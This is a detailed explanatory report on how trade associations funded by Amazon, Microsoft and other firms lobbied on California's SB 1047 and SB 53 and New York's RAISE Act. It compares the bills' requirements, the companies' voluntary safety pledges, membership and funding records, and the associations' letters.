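# Trade Associations and the Lobbying of Amazon, Microsoft and Other Members on State Frontier AI Bills

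## The three bills, the voluntary pledges and the associations

In 2024 and 2025, the legislatures of California and New York passed three bills on the safety of the most capable AI models: California's SB 1047 and SB 53, both by State Senator Scott Wiener, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. All three aimed to make large developers write down and publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the state. Amazon and Microsoft had already made voluntary pledges to do much of this, but trade associations that they help fund lobbied against the bills or for changes to them.

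When a company has pledged certain safety practices and its trade association sends a letter opposing a bill that would require similar ones, a shareholder or a legislator's aide may have to work out whether the company itself fought the bill. It may have, but the letter does not show that it did. Associations have many members, and any one of them may have drafted the letter, gone along with it or objected in private.

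A company lobbies directly when it acts in its own name, through its staff, hired lobbyists or letters. It lobbies indirectly when an association it belongs to or funds lobbies in the association's name. Both kinds appear in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill for a hearing on 11 September 2025. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in support under its own name. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wrote jointly to ask for changes. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft is on the analysis's lists of registered supporters and opponents, though Anthropic's letter mentions Microsoft as one of several companies with similar safety practices of their own.

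This evidence supports firm statements about Anthropic and three associations. It does not yet show whether Amazon lobbied, because a company can lobby without registering a position in a bill analysis. Political statements tend to be less specific. The New York State Senate's press release on the signing of RAISE, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), calls the law a win "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". That may well be fair, but a claim about Amazon would need a filing or letter that names the company.

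### What the bills required

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at the leading edge of capability. Legislators needed a measurable criterion and chose the amount of computation used in training, with SB 53 setting the threshold at more than 10^26 operations. A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does when it finds them. SB 1047, the early drafts of SB 53 and the first version of RAISE call this document a "safety and security protocol", while the later texts call it a "frontier AI framework".

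Amazon, Microsoft and Google are also hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres and rent computing to others. Because they build their own models and rent out machines on which other developers train theirs, a bill can regulate them both as developers and as cloud providers, as SB 1047 would have done. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI laws and policies, the operator of a large computing cluster would have had to identify any customer using enough computing to train a model covered by the bill. The operator would also have had to assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, keep records for seven years and be able to shut the customer's machines down promptly. The bill defined a large cluster as one that could perform 10^20 operations per second. At that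 theoretical maximum, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days.

Neither SB 53 nor either version of RAISE imposes a duty of this kind. An objection to SB 1047 from a group whose members include hyperscalers could therefore have protected a cloud business, a model business or both.

SB 1047 also placed the heaviest requirements on developers of the three bills. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a safety framework, protections against theft and misuse, and the ability to shut the model down. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the bill defined in terms of mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million or harm of similar gravity. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting in his veto message, which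 the committee reprinted, that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He agreed that safety protocols "must be adopted" and set up an expert working group, which reported in June 2025.

SB 53 drew on that group's report and is much narrower. The committee's staff called it "very light-touch". A large developer must publish a safety framework describing its approach to subjects including risk thresholds, outside assessment and the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but the bill sets no standard that the framework has to meet. The developer must then comply with what it has written, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. Because each company writes the commitments it is held to, SB 53 is an unusually good test of how far an association's requests fit its members' pledges.

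Any comparison of the bills needs to include two versions of RAISE. Both houses passed the first, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The legislature made those changes through a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill that alters a law on terms agreed at signing. The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the entire article of law that RAISE had created and replaced it with a new one. According to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a client note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the amendment aligned RAISE with California's SB 53.

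| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE as passed (New York) | RAISE, final terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, or of costly fine-tuned versions; operators of large computing clusters | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations; the fullest duties fall on those with annual revenue over $500 million | Developers that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing to train such models | Same two tiers as SB 53 |
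| Main duties | Safety framework before training; shutdown capability; yearly outside audit; no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm; incident reports within 72 hours; customer checks by cluster operators | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; whistleblower protections | Publish a safety framework; keep test records; no deployment at unreasonable risk of critical harm; incident reports within 72 hours | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger; file a disclosure statement with a new state office |
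| Maximum penalties | 10% of the model's training compute cost for a first violation, 30% for later ones; cluster operators $50,000, then $100,000, up to $10 million for related violations | $1 million per violation | $10 million for a first violation, $30 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day for failing to file the disclosure statement |
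| Dates and outcome | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025; in force since January 2026 | Passed June 2025; Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 | Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047's percentage-based penalty caps would have been $10 million and $30 million, the same figures that New York's legislature put into RAISE the next year. The final version of RAISE reduced those figures to a tenth and dropped the ban on deploying a model at unreasonable risk. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is much shorter than California's 15 days.

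The terms of RAISE differ between versions of the text, so it helps to check which one a quotation comes from. The California committee's September 2025 analysis, which compares SB 53 with RAISE, gives RAISE's penalties as $10 million and $30 million, figures that were correct at the time but are now out of date. It also lists whistleblower protections in RAISE, citing an earlier print of the bill, but the text that passed has none.

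Both surviving laws are now in operation or close to it. New York's registration portal for large developers opened in November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft both earn far more than $500 million a year, so they count as large frontier developers if they have trained a model above the computing threshold.

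### What Amazon and Microsoft had promised

Amazon and Microsoft made two sets of voluntary pledges before any of the three bills reached a governor. These pledges are public commitments on safety that no regulator can enforce.

The Biden administration announced the first set of voluntary pledges on 21 July 2023, made by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) has eight items. The companies agreed to have their systems tested before release, partly by independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They promised to guard unreleased model weights and make it easy for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. They also agreed to develop ways to mark AI-generated content and to report publicly on what their systems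 can and cannot do. The last two items, on research into societal risks and on using AI for society's greatest challenges, are too general to hold any company to. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report published by PBS, pointed out that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

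The Seoul commitments went further. The British and South Korean governments announced them at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, while SB 1047 was before the California legislature. Amazon and Microsoft were among the sixteen initial signatories. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models' risks below them. If no safeguard could do that, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Signatories also promised to be open about how they carried this out, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They could change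 their approach if they publicly explained the change.

In the Seoul commitments, Amazon and Microsoft had accepted, on paper, something close to the strongest clause in SB 1047 and the first version of RAISE, the ban on release at unreasonable risk. But the commitments let each company set its own threshold and judge whether it has crossed it, while under the bills a court could have made the final decision about what was unreasonable. A company can sincerely keep the pledge and still dislike the clause, so opposing a bill does not by itself prove that a company broke its promise.

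Amazon said it was "proud to endorse" the Seoul commitments (AWSInsider, 2024). It and Microsoft then published the safety frameworks they had promised. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), which the company revised in February 2026, traces its origin to the commitments, and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* cites them in its first footnote. Twelve companies had published such documents by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

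When the New York legislature rewrote RAISE, it acknowledged in its findings in S. 8828 that the major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice. But it argued that disclosure had to be mandatory because the information was neither consistent nor sufficient across developers. Anthropic made a similar case for SB 53. It told the California committee that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many competitors already did, and that without a law developers might cut back their safety programmes to compete.

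### The associations

Eight trade associations recur in the record of the three bills. Their membership lists are a separate matter, and they change.

- TechNet is a national network of technology executives that lobbies in Congress and in state capitals.
- The Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA, is a long-established group for internet, computing and communications companies.
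- Chamber of Progress is a newer technology group that describes its politics as centre-left.
- BSA, in full BSA | The Software Alliance, speaks for companies that sell software to other businesses.
- NetChoice represents online businesses and often challenges state internet laws in court.
- The Software & Information Industry Association, or SIIA, covers software, data and information companies.
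- The California Chamber of Commerce, or CalChamber, is the state's general business lobby, with members far outside technology.
- Tech:NYC represents technology companies in New York City.

Whether an association's position can fairly be attributed to a particular member depends partly on how broad the association is. CalChamber represents so many kinds of business that its position on an AI bill may be weak evidence of any one member's view. TechNet and CCIA more closely represent the companies that such a bill would regulate.

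### Positions, and the moments to use them

Groups that want a say on a California bill write to the committee hearing it, and staff list them in the bill analysis under positions such as support, oppose, neutral and oppose unless amended. A neutral group is not asking legislators to pass or stop the bill, often because it has won the changes it wanted. The position people most often misreport is "oppose unless amended", which means that the group opposes the bill as written but would drop its opposition if the author made named changes. Those changes can range from tidying up a definition to removing most of the bill. In September 2025, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet held this position on SB 53. They thanked the author for earlier amendments and asked for, among many other things, a 60-day "right to cure", or time to correct a violation before any penalty.

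The September analysis shows several ways to misread such a list. Its opening summary names two outright opponents, Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. The full list on the last page has five, including a "Business Software Association", which is presumably BSA. The list has headings for support and for each kind of opposition but none for neutral, so readers cannot distinguish a group that has withdrawn its opposition from one that never took an interest. NetChoice and SIIA are absent, and the reason isn't clear from the list alone. The staff also warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments were printed only the week before.

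Dates matter as much as labels, since a letter may object to parts of a bill that a later version dropped. SB 53 passed through every stage at which a group can act, and LegiScan's legislative tracking page, *CA SB53* (2025), dates each one.

Bills go first to policy committees, which hear witnesses in public and whose staff write the fullest analyses. Opponents do not always gain there. For example, the committee's earlier *SB 53* analysis, from July 2025, proposed amendments that made the bill stricter, including yearly outside audits from 2030. The appropriations committee of each house then considers what a bill will cost the state. It puts expensive bills on a "suspense file" and decides on them in a batch, with little public discussion. The committee can amend a bill or keep it from advancing. SB 53 went onto the file in the Senate in April and in the Assembly in August, and came out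 with amendments both times.

A bill's text can still change when it reaches the floor, where the whole house votes. The Assembly amended SB 53 on 2 and 5 September and sent it back to the privacy committee for a hearing on 11 September. By then the bill no longer required audits, and its maximum penalty had dropped from $10 million to $1 million. The committee's staff attributed these changes to "opposition concerns" but not to any one group. The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September. The Senate, which had passed a much more limited version by 37 votes to 0 in May, accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 29 votes to 8.

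The governor acts last in both states but has more influence over a bill's text in New York. A California governor can sign a bill, veto it or let it become law unsigned, but cannot rewrite it, so an association that has lost in the legislature can ask only for a veto. SB 53 reached Newsom on 23 September and he signed it six days later. In New York the governor can bargain over the text after both houses have passed it, so groups lobbying Hochul's office during the roughly six months that RAISE waited for a signature could seek changes as well as a veto. In her signing memorandum, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". New York also has no close equivalent of California's bill analyses, which list registered positions. Groups there circulate memoranda instead, which a researcher has to find one at a time.

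## Finding out which companies fund which associations

Before connecting an association's position in a bill analysis or memorandum with Amazon or Microsoft, a researcher has to show that the company was a member of the association, or paid it, when the association took the position. Four kinds of record help, and checking them in this order saves time: the association's website, member lists in its letters, the company's yearly statement of its payments to such groups, and tax and lobbying filings. The first three can often settle membership. The filings mainly deal with money and contain less about individual members than one might expect.

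### The association's website

Many associations list their members online, and some also name their directors. TechNet's Executive Council, as listed on its website in June 2026, included David Zapolsky, Amazon's chief global affairs and legal officer, and Kent Walker, who holds a similar post at Google. CCIA's undated *Board of Directors & Executives* page lists Daniel O'Connor of Amazon as vice chairman and shows that Google and Apple also have seats.

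A board seat is stronger evidence than a logo on a member page, because directors help run the association. According to Amazon's *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* (2025), whoever holds Zapolsky's post oversees the company's public policy teams and annually reviews its payments to groups that may lobby on its behalf. Zapolsky's seat is therefore especially telling, since the executive who reviews Amazon's payments to TechNet also sits on TechNet's council. This doesn't show that Zapolsky saw any particular letter.

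Association websites show only current members. TechNet announced a new council chair and a new member on 30 June 2026, so even a list from earlier that month is now out of date. To find out who belonged when an older letter was sent, readers can look for an archived copy of the member page from around that date, or for announcements of new members.

Announcements can at least show the latest date by which a company had joined. TechNet's *Member Announcements* page places OpenAI and Anthropic in separate batches, both earlier than one that included Cohere, which builds AI models for businesses. Axios' *TechNet's new members include chips, AI companies* (2024) dates the Cohere batch to 1 October 2024, so OpenAI and Anthropic had joined by then. But that was just after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so the sequence can't show whether either company was a member while TechNet was lobbying on that bill.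 Associations also don't usually put out a press release when a member leaves.

### Member lists in letters

Some associations list their members in the letters they send to legislators. These lists are the best evidence of membership because they have the same date as the association's position. On 21 August 2025, the Business Software Alliance (2025), or BSA, wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee to oppose SB 53, which it considered too prescriptive. The letter's first footnote names 40 members, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and Cohere, but not Amazon, Google, Meta or Anthropic.

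The footnote begins "BSA's members include", so the list may be incomplete. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, describes itself as a member of BSA for Europe and Asia Pacific but, like Amazon, is not in the footnote. A company could therefore belong to a regional part of BSA without appearing in an American letter. To rule out a similar membership for Amazon, a researcher needs to check Amazon's own records.

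### The companies' yearly statements

Amazon's latest statement covers 2025 and names every American trade association, coalition, non-profit and social welfare organisation that received $10,000 or more through the company's Public Policy Office that year. The list includes TechNet, CCIA, Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, SIIA, CalChamber and Tech:NYC, but not BSA. BSA's own list agrees with Amazon's, so attributing BSA's letter to Amazon would be a mistake. Amazon could have paid BSA less than $10,000, or paid it from another office's budget.

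Amazon's 2025 statement does not show how much the company paid each group or how much of that money went on lobbying. Investors complained of the same omissions for 2023, when Amazon named 656 groups, in a shareholder proposal on the website of the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility.

It does give exact figures for campaign contributions, including some to associations' political action committees, which they use to support candidates. In 2025 Amazon gave $50,000 to TechNet's California committee and $20,000 to CalChamber's. These payments show a financial link with both groups beyond membership dues, but they don't show spending on any bill.

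Microsoft names far fewer groups but gives more detail about the money. The most recent list on its *Public policy engagement* page is for the fiscal year that ended on 30 June 2024, when SB 1047 was still in the legislature and neither SB 53 nor RAISE existed. The list, *Trade Association (501c6) Memberships FY24*, has 20 groups. Tech:NYC is the only one of them among the eight associations that recur in the record of the three bills. BSA is absent, although it named Microsoft as a member 14 months later.

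Microsoft had certainly paid BSA in the past. On Microsoft's *Trade Association (501c6) Memberships FY18*, BSA is among the groups that received between $100,000 and $499,999. There are several possible reasons for its absence in 2024:

- The list has a minimum payment. According to an older copy of Microsoft's *Public policy engagement* page, the company lists groups to which it pays more than $25,000 a year.
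- The list covers only part of the company. Under Microsoft's policy on political engagement, which it revised in August 2025, the list is of payments by its Corporate, External and Legal Affairs department. The 2018 list has that department's name at the top, but the 2024 list is headed "US Government Affairs", which sounds narrower. Another team may pay BSA.
- Microsoft may have left BSA and rejoined.

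A group's absence from Microsoft's list is weak evidence that Microsoft isn't a member, so Microsoft's membership in TechNet, CCIA, Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, SIIA and CalChamber is unconfirmed. The record links Amazon to seven of the eight associations, but links Microsoft only to BSA and Tech:NYC.

Google and Meta also publish lists, both without amounts. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* covers the groups that receive "the most substantial contributions" from its American policy team, but Google doesn't define "substantial". Meta calls its 2025 list "representative", so some groups may be missing. All four companies say they do not necessarily agree with everything the groups do. Google says on its *Transparency* page that it forbids associations to use its money for "political expenditures", and Microsoft bars them from spending its money on election advertising.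 Microsoft's ban does not stop an association from using dues to lobby on a bill.

### How much of the dues goes on lobbying

American companies can usually deduct association dues from their taxable income, but not the part that pays for lobbying. Associations therefore tell their members what share of their dues they can't deduct. Microsoft asks for this figure from each group it pays $25,000 or more, and publishes it beside a range for the total payment.

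In fiscal year 2024, Microsoft paid Tech:NYC between $25,000 and $99,000, of which $3,600 (about 4% to 14%) was non-deductible. It also paid the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest general business lobby, between $500,000 and $999,999, of which $283,500 (about 28% to 57%) was non-deductible.

These are the most precise figures that any of the companies provides about its indirect lobbying, but they cover a year's lobbying on every subject, together with any political contributions. They are also usually averages, because an association calculates the percentage of its dues income that went on lobbying and applies it to all its members, whether or not they cared about a particular bill. The $3,600 figure therefore doesn't show that Microsoft spent that amount fighting RAISE through Tech:NYC, and the dates don't match either.

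### What the official filings show and hide

The main official filings do not show how much any one member paid towards an association's work on a particular bill. They can still be used to confirm, for example, that a company or an association lobbied on the bill.

In California, companies and associations that employ lobbyists report to the Secretary of State every quarter on Form 635. They list the bills they lobbied on and the agencies they lobbied, and give totals for their own lobbyists, outside lobbying firms and other costs. They don't have to break down this spending by bill or say whether they supported or opposed each one. The state's special rules for coalitions that exist mainly to lobby don't cover ordinary trade associations, so the members of those associations don't have to itemise their dues.

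If SB 53 appears on a form filed by Amazon or TechNet, that filer lobbied on the bill directly, but neither form connects the company to the association. Amazon says it reported $1,725,399 in lobbying expenses in California for 2025, more than in any other state, but that figure covers every subject on which it lobbied there. A low figure doesn't prove that a company was inactive. Amazon had registered lobbyists in Illinois but no reportable expenses, and it notes that states differ in what they count as lobbying.

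New York comes closest to showing who funds trade associations. Lobbyists there report the bills they worked on every two months, and their clients do so every six months. Under the state's source-of-funding rules, an organisation that spends over $15,000 a year on lobbying in New York must also name anyone who gave it more than $2,500, if that lobbying makes up at least 3% of its total spending. A group that works mainly in New York, such as Tech:NYC, is more likely to reach 3% than a national association like TechNet or CCIA, which can spend a good deal in Albany and stay below it. Even when an association names its funders, the filing does not link their payments to particular bills.

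Federal lobbying reports are the least helpful for state bills. Amazon's report to the U.S. Senate (2025), filed on 22 July 2025, gives a single total for lobbying expenses and lists issues without amounts. Companies can also choose among accounting methods. One uses the definitions in the federal lobbying law, which exclude state lobbying, and another uses a tax law definition that includes it, so two companies' totals may cover different kinds of lobbying.

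Federal totals can also be too low. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2025), a press release from a watchdog group, describes a legal strategy Google used to remove its executives' lobbying from its federal disclosures. Federal rules require an association to name members that pay more than $5,000 in a quarter and actively take part in planning the lobbying, unless it already lists those members on its website.

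An association's tax return, Form 990, is better for assessing the association as a whole. It shows total income and spending and names the directors, so it is a good way to find out who was on a board in a past year. An attached schedule can show how much the association received in dues and how much it spent on lobbying and politics. But the public version doesn't show what individual members paid, and the lobbying figure isn't broken down by state or bill. The returns also come late, since an association with an extension can file its return for 2025 as late as November 2026.

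To work out one member's contribution to one campaign, a researcher would need the member's dues, the share spent on lobbying, the share of that lobbying done in the state, and the share of the state lobbying that concerned the bill. Microsoft's lists give a range for the dues and a figure for the part spent on lobbying. Only the association knows the rest, if it keeps such records.

Inconsistent names also make filings harder to find. CalMatters' *Microsoft Corporation* page, part of a database on California politics, lists at least nine versions of the name of Microsoft's political action committee, including one that misspells "political", so a search for a single version can easily miss filings. BSA's name varies too. The California committee's list includes a "Business Software Association", which it is fairly safe to assume was BSA, because BSA wrote a letter opposing SB 53.

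### Who belongs to what

The table below shows the memberships and payments for which there is evidence. "Listed" means the group is on the company's own list for 2025. Microsoft's entries come from its list for the year to June 2024 unless they have another date. "Unconfirmed" means there is no good evidence either way. Besides the eight main associations, the table includes the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, because it opposed SB 53, and the US Chamber of Commerce.

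| Association | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | Listed; council seat in June 2026 | Unconfirmed | Listed; council seat in June 2026 | Listed | Joined by October 2024 | Joined by October 2024 |
| CCIA | Listed; vice chairman of board (undated) | Unconfirmed | Listed; board seat (undated) | Listed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Chamber of Progress | Listed; member in August 2025 | Unconfirmed | Listed; member in August 2025 | Not listed in 2025; unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
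| BSA | Not listed in 2025; not in August 2025 footnote | Member in August 2025 | Not listed in 2025; not in August 2025 footnote | Not listed in 2025; not in August 2025 footnote | Member in August 2025 | Not in August 2025 footnote |
| NetChoice | Listed | Unconfirmed | Listed | Listed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| SIIA | Listed | Unconfirmed | Listed | Listed, but as a "third-party group" | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
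| CalChamber | Listed | Member in fiscal year 2021; later unconfirmed | Listed | Listed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Tech:NYC | Listed | Paid $25,000–$99,000 | Listed | Listed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Listed | Unconfirmed | Listed | Listed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| US Chamber of Commerce | Listed | Paid $500,000–$999,999 | Listed | Listed; board seat in 2024 and 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

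Amazon and Google list payments, which can be for something other than membership, such as sponsoring an event. For TechNet and CCIA, the board seats make membership close to certain. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) names Amazon, Google, Apple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among Chamber of Progress's members.

Erin Egan, Meta's chief privacy officer, holds the company's seat on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's board. Egan is on copies of the board list from 2024 and 2026, so Meta probably had the seat in 2025 too.

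### Three common mistakes

Companies join and leave trade associations, so a member list from one year may not show who belonged when an association sent a letter in another. CalChamber is on Microsoft's *Trade Association (501c6) Memberships FY21* but not on its 2024 list, so the 2021 membership can't be used to connect Microsoft with CalChamber's lobbying on SB 53 in 2025. Tech Oversight Project's *Amazon's DC Influence Operation* (2023), a memo by an advocacy group that campaigns against the large technology companies, names Facebook as a founder of Chamber of Progress. But the 2025 list from Meta, Facebook's parent company, doesn't include Chamber of Progress, and Bloomberg Government didn't mention Meta either. Meta may still have been a member, but its role as a founder isn't enough to connect it with a letter from 2025.

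"Big Tech" groups don't all have the same members, though people write as if they do. BSA and Chamber of Progress both opposed SB 53 outright, but the evidence connects BSA with Microsoft and OpenAI, and Chamber of Progress with Amazon and Google. An article that blamed all four companies for both groups' opposition would be wrong to connect Amazon and Google with BSA, and would have no evidence connecting Microsoft and OpenAI with Chamber of Progress. Even Amazon's link with Chamber of Progress is complicated by the group's statement, in its profile on National Law Review's *Chamber of Progress* page, that its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions.

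Five of the six companies in the table have belonged to TechNet, so a TechNet letter is little help in distinguishing between them. Anthropic, which had joined TechNet by October 2024, supported SB 53 in its own name while TechNet was asking for changes.

The last mistake is to confuse trade associations with think tanks. Companies fund both, and both sign the same letters, but a trade association represents its members' common interests, while a think tank publishes research and opinion under its own name. Amazon puts both in one alphabetical list, where TechNet appears alongside the Brookings Institution, the libertarian Cato Institute and the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Amazon is unlikely to agree with all of them. Meta's page is easier to use because it separates associations from other third parties, although it puts SIIA, a trade association, with the other third parties.

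Congressional lists of supporters can be just as mixed. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* has 25 names, including TechNet, NetChoice, SIIA, a university and the Abundance Institute, a think tank that Amazon, Google and Meta help fund. The Abundance Institute's support is poor evidence of what Amazon wanted. TechNet's support is better evidence because Amazon is a member, but it is still indirect. Microsoft is listed under its own name, so its support doesn't have to be inferred from an association's.

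## California's SB 1047: separating company letters from association letters

In 2024 both companies and associations wrote to California's legislators about SB 1047. The associations' letters are much easier to find, which makes it easy to treat them as evidence of the companies' own positions.

The associations' record runs from March to September:

- 11 March: Chamber of Progress (2024) wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee to oppose the bill. It argued that the bill favoured large existing models over new ones, but praised CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.
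- 26 March: CalChamber and seven other groups, including TechNet, CCIA and SIIA, sent the same committee a much longer letter of opposition, which CCIA (2024) has on its website.
- 1 April: BSA (2024) wrote separately to the committee's chair.
- 8 May: CalChamber's coalition, by now ten groups, told the Senate Appropriations Committee that amendments made in April had not met its concerns. SIIA (2024) posted this letter.
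- 11 June: BSA (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, whose staff listed it a week later as "oppose unless amended".
- 22 August: The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed.
- 23 August: In CalChamber's *Floor Alert*, the coalition urged legislators to vote no. The groups signed with logos, so a text search for "TechNet" will miss it.
- 27 August: Eight groups, among them Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, asked for a veto. The copy from NetChoice (2024) has only the month, but R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) gives the day.
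- 30 August: SIIA (2024) and the Consumer Technology Association sent a veto request of their own.
- 6 September: CalChamber's coalition made its final plea in CalChamber's *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024). TechNet and CCIA were among the 14 signatories, but SIIA was not.

Meanwhile, the bill passed the Senate 32 to 1 in May and the Assembly 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended version 30 to 9, according to Bustamante (2024) in *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*.

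The ten letters are not ten independent opinions, because the same CalChamber employee, Ronak Daylami, signed the coalition's letters in March, May and September, and whole passages recur from one to the next. The 26 March letter contains most of the arguments, so it is the best one to test.

### The letter of 26 March

The coalition was objecting to the bill as it stood on 20 March. The next version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), shows both the old and new wording, so readers can check the coalition's claims against the earlier text.

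| Objection in March | Did it fit the March text? | What later amendments did |
|---|---|---|
| Developers could not train models, because a safety finding had to come first | No; training could go ahead with precautions | Dropped the finding and applied the precautions to every covered model |
| Developers would answer for other people's modifications | Largely | Narrowed the duty but kept it |
| The definition of a covered model was vague and would soon be out of date | Yes | Replaced the vague test with a cost threshold and let a state body update the computing figures |
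| Size is a poor measure of a model's risk | An argument about policy, not wording | Nothing |
| Developers could face criminal liability | Yes, for perjury | Removed the perjury penalty |
| Civil penalties were too high | The coalition quoted them accurately | Kept the percentages but applied them to a smaller cost |
| Developers would have to report "unsafe" behaviour that the bill did not define | Yes | Limited reports to incidents that raise the risk of critical harm |
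| A new state office would have too much power | An argument about policy | Removed the office but kept a supervisory board |
| Cloud providers would have intrusive duties | Largely | Narrowed the duties but kept them |
| The bill would clash with federal rules | Partly | Required developers to consider official guidance instead of following all of it |

The coalition's most dramatic claim was that the bill would stop developers from training frontier models. Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To do so, it had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had, or was close to having, a hazardous capability, such as helping someone build a weapon that causes mass casualties. The coalition called this a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer had to train a model to test it but could not train it before making the determination.

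That misreads the bill, which required the developer to determine whether it could make the finding. If it could not, it could still train the model after taking precautions that included cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down and a written safety framework. The bill barred training only if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Senate Judiciary Committee staff pointed this out in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a bill analysis for a hearing on 2 April, and expected most developers to be unable to make the finding before training. Chamber of Progress was therefore more accurate when it called the finding "effectively impossible", though it too predicted that development would halt.

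In April Wiener made the finding optional and renamed it a "limited duty exemption". The coalition called this "a distinction without a difference", which was mostly fair, since developers without the exemption still had to take the same precautions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, quoted CalChamber's catch-22 passage to explain why the exemption put developers in an impossible position. But the committee resolved this by abolishing the exemption, which made the bill stricter because every developer of a covered model then had to take the precautions.

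The coalition's objection to making developers responsible for other people's modifications was stronger. Under the March text, a model counted as hazardous even if its dangerous ability appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned it (trained it further on new data) to show what it could do. Before releasing a model without a safety determination, the developer also needed reasonable safeguards to stop people from using it to create another model that caused critical harm. This is hard for a company that publishes its model weights, because anyone can then alter the model. However, the coalition wrote as if developers would have to block every conceivable misuse, when the bill required reasonable safeguards.

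After quoting CalChamber's complaint that the shutdown duty would prevent developers from releasing open-source models, the privacy committee limited the duty to copies and derivatives that the developer controls. Under its June text, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations would become responsible for the result. Below that threshold, the original developer would remain responsible, but staff doubted that this could work. They calculated that OpenAI's models begin to change their behaviour after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, or fragments of text. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many.

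In August and September the coalition compared the bill to holding an engine's designer responsible for any dangerous car that someone else built around it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, argued in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, an August 2024 CalMatters report, that technology companies would only be meeting the standard that applies to nearly every other American product. The underlying disagreement is whether a model is more like a component or a finished product, which no amendment could settle.

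The coalition made a good point about how the computing threshold was drafted. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024" and others that could be expected to perform as well, but a developer might struggle to tell whether its model was in the second group. The coalition was still quoting the words "in 2024" in May, although Wiener had agreed to remove them from the main definition and they are struck out there in the April print.

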